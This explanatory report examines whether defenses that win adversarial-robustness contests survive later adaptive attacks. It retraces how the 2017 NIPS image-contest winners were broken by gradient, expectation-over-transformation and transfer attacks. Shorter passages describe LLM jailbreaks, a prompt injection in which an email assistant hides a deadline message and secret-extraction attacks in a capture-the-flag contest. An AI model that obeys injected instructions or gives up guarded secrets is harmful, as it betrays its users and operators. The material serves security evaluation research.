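# Do defenses that win adversarial robustness competitions survive later adaptive attacks?

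## What does a defense show by winning a robustness competition?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A robustness competition measures this ability by having participants attack models that other participants or the organisers have equipped with defenses. Researchers at Google Brain organised such a contest for image classifiers in 2017, and later contests have covered malware detectors, deepfake detectors, chatbots and AI agents that read email or write code.

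The winning defense did better than its rivals against the attacks that other teams submitted by the deadline, under the contest's rules. People who want to rely on it need to know how it will do against new attacks from people who have had time to study it. How well the contest result predicts this depends on what the contest's attackers knew and could try, and on how the organisers scored the defenses.

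### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as small but worst-case, and notes that the model gives its wrong answer with high confidence. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows an altered photograph of a digital clock that an image classifier labelled "space heater", although no pixel value had changed by more than 16 on a scale of 256.

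Attacks on language models are usually written as text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) generated a jailbreak that asked how to make "disruptive materials" from easily obtained resources and presented the request as research for a spy thriller.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's or user's. The text is often in material the model reads while doing a task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant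 complies, and the summary looks ordinary to the user. Here the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### What the attacker knows

No defense withstands an attacker who may do anything. Such an attacker can make a classifier answer "space heater" by replacing a photograph of a clock with one of a space heater. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they may change and what resources they have. In the 2017 contest, the organisers drew the limit on each pixel's change at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps out of 255, and gave attack programs 500 seconds for every 100 images (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*).

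Knowledge is the assumption that matters most in what follows. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and the defense's code. For an image classifier this permits a direct calculation. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels, which shows how to nudge each pixel so that the error grows, takes a small step in that direction, trims the result back to the permitted limit, and repeats:

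$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $L$ is the model's error, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ is the trimming. This method is called projected gradient descent.

A black-box attacker lacks the model's weights, so much depends on whether the attacker can query the model, meaning feed it inputs and see its outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's scores for every possible answer from those who see only the answer. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) describe a 2018 contest they organised, which allowed attackers 1,000 queries per image and showed them only the model's final decision.

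The 2017 contest allowed no queries, so attackers had to use transfer attacks, in which they build adversarial examples on their own model and use them unchanged against the target. Kurakin and colleagues report that between a few percent and almost all of these examples still work on the target, depending on the models and data. Attackers can increase this share by building examples that fool several models at once. Still, Brendel and colleagues considered such unspecific attacks much easier to defend against than attacks made for one particular model.

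An adaptive attack is one made for a particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) has the strictest definition, in which the attacker starts after the defenders have completely specified the defense, uses knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams had to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string. All three prize-winning defenses planted fake secrets as decoys. Successful attackers collected the decoys first and then told the model to ignore them. They had worked out what the defense did without access to its code.

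Adaptive attacks are needed largely because of gradient masking, in which some defenses make attacks hard to compute without removing the inputs that fool the model. If a defense makes the gradient useless, projected gradient descent fails to find those inputs, and the defense looks strong. An attacker may still find them in another way, for instance by transferring examples that fool a different model. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training, aims to remove these inputs, though Kurakin and colleagues warn that it too can mask gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

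### The organisers' case for contests

When an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the defense is good or the attack was bad. Kurakin and colleagues start from this difficulty. In ordinary machine learning, researchers can hold back some data and measure the error on it, because future inputs will resemble that data. An attacker can choose inputs that don't, so a defense can pass every attack its designers prepared and still fall to one that works in a way they did not anticipate. A proof would resolve this uncertainty, but neural networks are difficult to analyse theoretically.

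They describe a contest as a "useful intermediate form of evaluation" in which independent teams build the attacks and both sides have an incentive to win. They concede that a contest is less conclusive than a proof, but think it simulates real security much better than a test run by the defense's own developers.

Later studies support the low opinion of self-testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the defenses' creators had tried adaptive attacks on their own work, which hardly anybody did in 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen with well-known tools. They found that researchers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. Nasr and colleagues ran a similar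 test on twelve defenses for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

How hard rival teams try to break a particular defense depends on the competition's rules. In 2017, an attack earned a point for each image on which it fooled each defense, across more than a hundred defenses that the attacking team could neither see nor query. Teams did best by finding image changes that fooled models in general. Even if a team had known how one unusual defense worked, breaking it would have earned only about one percent of the available points, so teams had very little reason to focus on the eventual winner. Later competitions gave attackers more reason to target the strongest defenses. Brendel and colleagues scored attacks only against the five best models, and in the 2024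 game, breaking a defense earned more points the fewer teams had broken it.

### Kinds of contest, and which have a winning defense

In a tournament, teams submit attacks and defenses as programs, and the organisers run them against each other. In the 2017 contest, the organisers tested 107 defenses and 156 attacks on 5,000 images they had kept secret. The 2018 contest of Brendel and colleagues was also a tournament, but teams kept resubmitting for over three months while their opponents did the same.

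The format has since moved to language models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports on a tournament held in March and April 2026, to which teams submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders. Every entry ran on the same model, gpt-oss-20b, so teams competed through the code around it, which set the prompts, handled memory and checked outputs. The final rounds used 21 scenarios that the organisers had held back. An attacker had up to ten tries per battle and could learn from the defender's earlier replies.

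A capture-the-flag game has a defense phase and an attack phase. In the 2024 contest, teams first wrote a defense for a chatbot whose instructions contained a six-character secret. They could add their own instructions and two output filters. A chatbot that refuses every request keeps its secret, so the organisers checked that each one still answered ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of 72 submissions. In the attack phase, teams could practise on any defense without limit, using dummy secrets, before trying to extract the real one, when they lost points for each conversation. A defense was worth $0.85^n$ after $n$ other teams had extracted its secret, and the defense with the highest remaining value won. Every defense was broken at least once, including the winner, which was the one that the fewest teams broke.

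In public red-teaming contests, the organisers instead choose the models, usually commercial ones, and members of the public attack them for prizes. Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for these contests, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the contest had 22 models and a prize fund of 171,800 dollars. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later contest in the same arena with 13 models. Nobody enters a defense in these contests or wins a prize for one, but the organisers publish a ranking of the models, and the top-ranked model is the closest thing to a winning defense.

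A bounty pays people for the breaks they find and doesn't have to rank anything. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bounty, run by Gray Swan, for prompt injections against the kind of agent software that companies deploy.

Only tournaments and capture-the-flag games have a winning defense, meaning a team's submission that beat others and that someone could test again later. For red-teaming contests and bounties, the comparable question is whether a model that did well continued to do well. This is harder to answer because the developer may change the model or its safeguards in the meantime.

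### Three ways to keep score

Take a contest with a set $A$ of attacks and $N$ images. Write $c(a,k) = 1$ if the defense classifies image $k$ correctly after attack $a$ has altered it, and $c(a,k) = 0$ if it does not. The average score is the defense's accuracy averaged over all the attacks:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} c(a,k)$$

The worst-attack score is its accuracy against the single attack that hurts it most:

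$$\text{worst-attack} = \min_{a \in A} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} c(a,k)$$

The all-or-nothing score is the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack:

$$\text{all-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} c(a,k)$$

Suppose a defense faces two attacks on ten images. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 3, and attack B fools it on images 4 and 5.

| | Images 1–3 | Images 4–5 | Images 6–10 | Correct |
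|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack A | wrong | right | right | 7 of 10 |
| Under attack B | right | wrong | right | 8 of 10 |
| Under both | no | no | yes | 5 of 10 |

The average score is 75%, the worst-attack score is 70% and the all-or-nothing score is 50%. The all-or-nothing score is never higher than the worst-attack score, because an image that survives every attack also survives the worst one, and the worst-attack score is never higher than the average, because it is the lowest of the scores being averaged.

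If a third attack fools the defense on no images, the average rises to 83% and the other two scores don't change. Many weak attacks therefore make a defense look more robust than it is when the organisers judge it by its average. If the third attack instead fools the defense on image 6 alone, the all-or-nothing score drops to 40% while the worst-attack score remains 70%. Adding attackers can lower an all-or-nothing score but never raise it, so these scores are hard to compare between a contest with five attackers and one with fifty.

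The 2017 organisers ranked defenses by their average score across attacks and afterwards computed each defense's score against its worst attack. The winner averaged 95% but scored 12% against its worst attack. A separate 2018 tournament, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, used all-or-nothing scoring, which credits a defense for an image only if it withstands every attack. This comes closest to measuring security in practice, since a real attacker who has several methods will use whichever works on the image at hand. Brendel and colleagues applied the same idea to distances. For each image, they took the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model, and they scored the model by the median size of these changes.

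Red-teaming contests report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Like an average score, this rate falls when many attempts are clumsy, and it reveals little about what a persistent attacker will eventually achieve. Jain and colleagues show how much persistence can matter in a separate experiment on three commercial models. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 1% of battles on the first try, and in 8 to 17% of the same battles when attackers had up to fifteen tries.

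### What counts as surviving

A retest is an evaluation of a contest defense, done after the contest by people who did not build it. A defense collapsed if it showed little or no robustness in the retest, weakened if it lost a substantial part of its score, and held if it lost a few points. A collapsed defense need not have zero accuracy; falling back to the level of an undefended model is enough. If no independent evaluation has turned up, the defense counts as not retested. This is common and should not be treated as survival, because the defense may be unbroken only because nobody attacked it.

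Some retests are also harder than others because they allow the attacker more than the contest's threat model did. Researchers disagree about whether these harder retests are fair. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends that attackers follow exactly the threat model under which the defenders claimed to be secure. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue in effect that some threat models are too weak for a claim of security under them to be worth making. They argue that any serious attacker will consider that a defense may be in place, and that in their experience defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

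Both positions seem right, but about different claims. A white-box break shows that a contest result will not carry over to settings where the weights or code leak. It does not show that the result was wrong if the contest was between opponents who could not see each other's submissions. A break under the contest's own rules is more damaging, because it reveals a weakness that the contest was supposed to catch.

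A later attack can also be stronger than the contest's attacks in one respect and weaker in another. When Athalye and Carlini retested the method behind the 2017 winner, they had its weights, but they changed each pixel by no more than 4 steps, the smallest of the contest's four limits. Xie and colleagues retested the 2017 winner with attacks built without access to it, as in the contest, but allowed 32 steps, twice the contest's maximum. They also switched from the average score to an all-or-nothing score. That kind of switch can lower a defense's score even without a new attack, as in the ten-image example, where the score falls from 75% to 50% on the same data.

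It also matters which model the later evaluators tested. Contest entries are often built only for the contest, and an evaluator may have only a published model that uses the same method. Xie and colleagues' method won the 2018 all-or-nothing tournament with a different underlying network from the one in most of their experiments. Under the same 100-step white-box attack, the winning entry scored about five points below the published model. A difference that small won't make a failed defense look successful, but it can obscure whether a defense held or weakened. Retesting the winning entry therefore gives better evidence about the contest than retesting a related model, which mainly tests the method.

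## What happened to the winners of the 2017 image competition?

The 2017 contest was part of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and ran from July to October 1. Teams uploaded their programs through Kaggle, a data-science competition website. They could enter a defense, a non-targeted attack, or a targeted attack. A non-targeted attack has to make a classifier give any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to make it give one particular wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues received 156 attacks for the final round, 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted.

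The organizers gave each attack program the secret images in batches of 100. Each batch had a limit of 4 to 16 steps on how much any pixel could change, and the organizers trimmed larger changes back to that limit. An attack scored nothing for images it failed to process in time. Attack and defense teams could test their programs in three practice rounds, but only average scores in the final round counted towards the ranking.

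The winner's score is an average over 145 attacks. The winner classified 691,044 images correctly, which was 95.3% of the total, so the total was 725,000 images, or 5,000 per attack. The other eleven attacks presumably crashed or ran out of time, since the rules excluded any attack that failed to process every image.

### Rankings by average and by worst attack

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-attack score | Seconds per 100 images |
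|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won the defense track and both attack tracks. Yet one attack in the contest fooled TSAIL's defense on 88% of the images. Ranking the top four defenses by each one's score against its most effective attack reverses their order. Rafael Moraes's defense, which finished 24th, scored highest of all 107 on this measure.

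A single attack that succeeds 88% of the time barely lowers an average over 145 attacks. Without it, TSAIL's average would have been 0.6 points higher, at 95.9%, and TSAIL led the second-placed team by 3 points. Many of the other attacks were weak. Up to 65 were targeted, and the best of those produced the target label only 40% of the time.

The organisers also calculated each non-targeted attack's success rate against the defense it fooled least often. The second-placed attack, by Sangxia Huang, fooled every defense on at least 34% of the images, so TSAIL's defense cannot have scored more than 66% against it. At least two attacks in the contest therefore held the winning defense far below its average score, and both came from people who could neither see nor query it.

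Kurakin and colleagues wrote that a model could do well on average and still fail if an adversary found the right inputs. But they concluded that practical applications might become reasonably robust against black-box attackers.

### The defense that won the first practice round

The baseline in 56th place came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to fix a fault in adversarial training. On large image collections, developers usually trained against a single-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount. This takes little compute, but a network can reduce its training error without becoming robust, by bending its error surface near each image so that the single gradient points in a poor direction for an attack.

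Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of training led to gradient masking. A version of Inception v3, a standard image classifier, trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images when a single-step attack was computed on the
classifier itself, and 36.3% when the same attack was computed on a different, undefended network. An attacker with the classifier's weights should do better than one without them, so the lower error rate in the first case is a sign of gradient masking. When the researchers took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rose to 64.8%.

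Their remedy was to compute some of the training attacks on other networks. They replaced half of the images in each batch with adversarial examples, computed either on the network being trained or on one of several fixed networks. The network being trained cannot influence the examples from the fixed networks, so it has to learn to classify them. In a test with 20 transferred attacks, a larger network trained this way had a worst-case error of 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 44.4% with no defense. They also proved that a network that resists the fixed attackers has bounded error against a future black-box attacker, provided the new attacker is not much stronger on average.

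The network came first of 70 submissions in the August practice round, with 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The researchers then published its weights. By October, the network averaged 77.3%, and its worst-attack score was 1.9%.

A comparison in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the release of the weights explains most of the drop, although attacks also improved in general between August and October. Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran TSAIL's winning attack method on six other networks, and the resulting images fooled this network 15.8% of the time. When they included this network in the set used to compute the attack, the images fooled it 95.4% of the time, even though the pixel limits were smaller on average. TSAIL's attack in the contest did include it, along with seven other public networks. The fourth-place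 team in the non-targeted track also used its gradients, because it was the strongest defense anyone had published.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, most of the top defenses in the final also built on the released network, usually by changing the image before the network classified it. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as erko, replaced each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window and passed the result to a group of adversarially trained networks. He computed attack images against four such networks, which misclassified all of them. With the filter in front, the same networks misclassified 39% of the images.

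Berdibekov pointed out that this was not quite a white-box test, because he had computed the attack without the filter. He also found that the filter did almost nothing for networks without adversarial training, and speculated that it was not really cleaning the images. Still, a very simple filter had given public networks a lot of protection against an attacker who did not expect it. Moraes got a similar benefit by randomly perturbing images before passing them to the released network. This raised the network's worst-attack score from 1.9% to 53.6% with no measurable increase in running time.

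Each of the first four defenses had such a step before its classifiers. Anil Thomas used a series of transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. TSAIL trained a neural network for this step.

### How the winning denoiser worked

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe TSAIL's method, the high-level representation guided denoiser, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. The method starts from the idea that a network that can predict the adversarial noise in an image can subtract it before the image reaches the classifier.

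The denoiser shrinks the image in several stages, so that each stage covers a larger region, and then expands it back to full size. Connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the expanding stage of the same resolution. The output is an estimate of the noise, and subtracting it from the altered image $x^*$ gives the cleaned image $\hat{x}$.

The obvious way to train such a network is to make the cleaned image match the original image $x$ pixel by pixel, by minimising

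$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1$$

Liao and colleagues tried this first, and it failed. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but on images altered by up to 16 steps with attacks on the undefended classifier, accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without a denoiser. The researchers measured the disturbance at each layer of the classifier and found that the small amount of remaining noise grew from layer to layer, until at the top layer it was almost as large as it was without the denoiser.

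They therefore changed what the denoiser had to match. They passed both the cleaned and the original image through the classifier, whose weights they kept fixed, and compared the results at a layer $l$ near the top:

$$L_{\text{guided}} = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

$f_l$ is the classifier's output at layer $l$. This training uses pairs of original and altered images and needs no labels. If $l$ is the layer of raw class scores, accuracy on the same test rises to 69.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images drops only from 76.7% to 76.2%.

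The guided denoiser leaves more pixel noise in the image than the attack added. Liao and colleagues concluded that it removes some of the adversarial noise and adds other noise that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. They also acknowledged that its effectiveness depends on how well the attacks in its training set represent the attacks used against it.

TSAIL's contest entry was larger than the model used in most of these experiments. It combined four classifiers, two with ensemble adversarial training, and each had its own denoiser. The denoisers were trained to match features at the last convolutional layer, just before the class scores, on images from 14 kinds of attack at the largest permitted pixel change. The entry averaged the four classifiers' class scores and chose the class with the highest average.

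The paper reports robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but acknowledges in a footnote that the white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks". The attacker in those tests had the classifier's weights but did not know that images passed through a denoiser first.

### Random resizing and padding

The second-placed team, iyswim, used no extra network at all. Its reasoning was that an attack which takes many small steps ends up relying on the exact arrangement of pixels in front of the network, so that moving the image slightly may spoil the effect. For each image, the entry did the following:

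1. It resized the image from 299 pixels on a side to a random size between 310 and 330.
2. It placed the result at a random position in a 331-pixel square and filled the rest with zeros.
3. It flipped the image left to right with probability one half.
4. It classified the result with the released ensemble-trained network.
5. It repeated these steps for 30 random patterns and averaged the predictions.

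An image 310 pixels wide fits into the square at 22 × 22 = 484 positions. All the permitted sizes together give 3,794 combinations of size and position, and flipping doubles that number. The attacker cannot know which combination the defense will draw. These steps raised the released network's average score from 77.3% to 92.4%.

In a separate paper on the method, the team had also considered attackers who knew about the randomization. The strongest computed an attack that worked on 21 fixed patterns at once. The team dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

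### Retests by attackers who had the weights

Projected gradient descent, the iterated attack, needs only the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. If a pixel can move at most 4 steps, one that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124.

What matters for the denoiser is which function the attacker differentiates. Write $t$ for the denoiser and $f$ for the classifier. The tests by Liao and colleagues followed the gradient of $f(x)$ and only afterwards put the image through $t$. But the defended system computes $f(t(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

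$$\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)), y\big) = J_t(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

Here $J_t(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to its input. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so standard software computes all this automatically.

Athalye and Carlini attacked the combined system in this way, without modifying the attack, and reduced its accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 4 steps. They also made it give any label they chose, with 100% success. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) needed changes of only 2 steps per pixel. Their copy of the defense had 75% accuracy when they attacked the classifier alone and 0% when they attacked the classifier and denoiser together.

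Randomization takes a little more work, because the gradient for one random pattern may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead raise the expected error over all the patterns. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big]$$

At each iteration, the attacker only needs to draw some random patterns, compute the gradient for each and average them. The defenders had supposed that an attacker would have to go through thousands of combinations. *Obfuscated Gradients* calls the technique expectation over transformation. It reduced accuracy from 32.8%, the defenders' own figure for their strongest attack, to 0.0% with changes of about 8 steps. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Uesato and colleagues reduced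 accuracy from 36% to about 1% with changes of 2 steps.

| Defense | Retest | Version | Largest pixel change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | Athalye and Carlini | Developers' released code | 4/255 | 0% after |
| Denoiser | Uesato and colleagues | Replication, matching class scores | 2/255 | 75% to 0% |
| Randomization | Uesato and colleagues | Without adversarial training | 2/255 | 36% to about 1% |
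| Randomization | *Obfuscated Gradients* | On ordinary Inception v3 | about 8/255 | 32.8% to 0.0% |

Uesato and colleagues are also known for a gradient-free attack, called SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trial and error. It draws a random pattern $v$ that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel value, moves the image a small distance $\delta$ along the pattern and then against it, and compares the errors:

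$$g = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Averaging thousands of these estimates gives a usable direction even if the defense contains a non-differentiable step. They used this direction to reduce the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at 2 steps. JPEG compression was one of the transformations in Anil Thomas's third-placed entry, but this experiment tested only that component, not the full entry.

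Attacks other than SPSA were enough to break the denoiser and the randomization defense. The denoiser had usable gradients, and earlier tests had overrated it because they attacked a different function from the one the defense computed. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on an adversarially trained classifier for small images. Its accuracy was 47% under projected gradient descent and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed on only 0.2% of the images, which suggests that the classifier had few weaknesses that projected gradient descent missed.

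None of these retests clearly used a contest entry exactly as submitted. Athalye and Carlini do not state whether they ran one denoiser or the four-model combination. Uesato and colleagues describe a denoiser trained on class scores, whereas the entry's denoisers matched features. They also deliberately tested each defense on its own, without added adversarial training. Both retests of randomization left out the contest entry's network, which had been trained with ensemble adversarial training.

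The full entries probably would not have done much better. The average of four denoised classifiers is still a function that an attacker can differentiate, and Xie and colleagues fooled groups of six networks on 94 to 99% of images with plain iterated attacks when they had all the weights. The network behind the randomization entry was also weak against attackers with its weights, as its score in the final showed. Averaging over 30 patterns might help the attacker, since it brings the defense's output closer to the expected output that the attack optimizes against. The methods collapsed, and the full entries very likely would too under white-box attack, but this is inferred from their parts rather than measured. At 2 or 4 steps, the full entries might have kept some accuracy.

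In the contest's defense, it never tested white-box robustness. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in their contest report that attackers who know about image-cleaning defenses can defeat them, and they praised the winner only for its results against black-box attacks. Liao and colleagues thought black-box attacks were the more realistic danger. Even Uesato and colleagues, who reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0%, credited it with progress against black-box attackers, citing the contest as evidence. So the white-box retests refute the denoiser paper's claim of white-box robustness, but to challenge the contest result, someone had to beat the defenses without access to their weights and without querying them.

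### Later attacks without queries

Without queries, attackers depend on transfer, but an iterated attack tends to find changes that exploit peculiarities of the networks on which they compute it. TSAIL's winning attack reduced the problem with momentum. It kept a running total of past gradients and moved each pixel according to the total:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_i, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_i, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\big)$$

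The factor $\mu$ sets how much weight old gradients keep. Directions that help at many steps add up, while those that help at only one step tend to cancel out.

Xie and colleagues added random resizing and padding to this attack. At each step, with probability 0.4, they resized and padded the image before computing the gradient, so the change had to work on many versions of the image. They reproduced the top three contest defenses and followed the contest's procedure, with 5,000 images and the same four limits on pixel changes.

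*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that looks ahead along the running total before computing each gradient, and averages the gradient over five copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The paper combined this with random resizing and with the translation-invariant attack, published earlier in 2019, which smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. It tested 1,000 images, always allowing the contest's largest change, 16 steps in pixel value.

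The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled each defense.

| Attack | Pixel limit | TSAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's attack, contest result | 4 to 16 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, without momentum | 4 to 16 | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, with momentum | 4 to 16 | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |
| TSAIL's attack, rerun by Lin and colleagues | 16 | 36.9% | 29.3% | 40.8% |
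| Translation-invariant attack with resizing | 16 | 84.8% | 75.3% | 80.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, full attack | 16 | 96.1% | 91.3% | 94.4% |

In the test by Xie and colleagues, TSAIL's winning defense still classified 77 to 80% of the images correctly, far more than the other two defenses. It counts as weakened because this is substantially below its contest average of 95.3%. That average is a generous baseline, though, because most of the 145 attacks it covers were weaker. TSAIL's own attack had already reduced the defense's accuracy to 86%.

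The iyswim result does not count as a retest, because all five members of that team co-wrote the paper and so were breaking their own defense. The attack also had two advantages that the phrase "without queries" leaves out. It used the same kind of random resizing as the defense, and it was computed on a set of networks that included the one inside the defense. An attacker in 2017 could have had both advantages, since the weights were public, but would have had to guess the resizing.

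Lin and colleagues had less of this help, since they computed their attack on four networks that had not been adversarially trained. It still reduced the three defenses to between 4 and 9% accuracy, at a pixel limit the contest allowed and without queries or access to the defenses' weights. Lin and colleagues identify the defenses as the contest's top three solutions but do not describe the networks inside them, so it is uncertain whether the denoiser they tested was the full four-model entry.

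Part of the difference between the two papers comes from the pixel limit. When Lin and colleagues reran TSAIL's attack at 16 steps, it fooled the denoiser 36.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% under the contest's mixture of limits. Its success against iyswim was lower than in the contest, 29.3% compared with 43.2%, probably because they did not compute the attack on the network inside that defense. But adding smoothing and resizing to the attack, at the same limit, raised its success against the denoiser from 36.9% to 84.8%. Resizing alone had achieved little against the denoiser in the earlier paper, so smoothing probably accounts for most of the increase. This would fit with the denoiser's training, because TSAIL used noise from standard gradient attacks, which smoothed noise does not closely resemble. Berdibekov had also seen attacks with smoothed noise fool defenses like his in the contest,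 on as many as 50 to 60% of images.

Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, who had been members of the winning team, TSAIL, wrote the translation-invariant attack paper with one other author. Within two years of the contest, they had published a way to defeat their own defense under conditions close to the contest's.

The 2017 contest's time limit might have ruled out the strongest of these attacks. TSAIL's contest attack took 10 steps on 8 networks, or 80 gradient computations per image, and used a median of 423 of the 500 seconds allowed per batch. The full attack by Lin and colleagues takes 16 steps on 4 networks with 5 copies of the image, or 320 gradient computations, and would probably have run out of time on the same machines. The translation-invariant attack needs only about 64, so by this rough count a team could have entered it. In Lin and colleagues' test, it fooled each of the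 top three defenses on at least three quarters of the images. The contest's result therefore depended more on which attacks people had thought of by October 2017 than on the limits set by the rules.

Stricter scoring also lowers the winner's result. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that the 2017 winner scored 13.4% against three attackers under all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an image only if the defense classifies it correctly under every attack. This test allowed pixel changes up to twice the contest's limit. But the winner would have scored at most 11.8% under the same scoring in 2017, with the original limits and no new attacks, because that was its score against the worst attack and an all-or-nothing score can't be higher.

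By the same reasoning, Moraes's entry could have had up to 53.6% and might well have won. Nobody appears to have retested it. It relied on random changes to the image before passing it to a network with public weights. Expectation over transformation works against such defenses, so the entry would probably not survive an attacker who had its code. It is harder to guess how it would do against the transfer attacks of 2018 and 2019. It withstood the contest's attacks on the released network better than any other entry, but it finished 24th, and those attackers had no reason to prepare for it.

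## Did the winners of the 2018 image competitions hold up?

Two tournaments in 2018 each changed a rule that had favoured weak defenses in 2017. The Adversarial Vision Challenge, part of the same conference (by then renamed NeurIPS), allowed attackers to query their target models. The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) still did not allow queries, but its organisers used all-or-nothing scoring.

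Teams that relied on adversarial training won both 2018 competitions. When other researchers later attacked models built with the winning methods, most of them lost a few points of accuracy, whereas the 2017 winners' methods had lost all of theirs. Most of these later tests used models that the teams had trained outside the competitions, not the entries themselves.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

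The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The defense track had 352 participants. Attackers looked for the smallest change that made a model err. The organisers measured each change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker could change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For each of 500 secret images, they took the smallest distance at which any of the top five attacks fooled a defense. The defense's final score was the median of these distances.

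Brendel and colleagues also required every model to be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same image. This ruled out random resizing, which had taken second place in 2017. Models also couldn't keep any memory of earlier queries, which ruled out defenses that store an attacker's starting images and recognise altered versions later.

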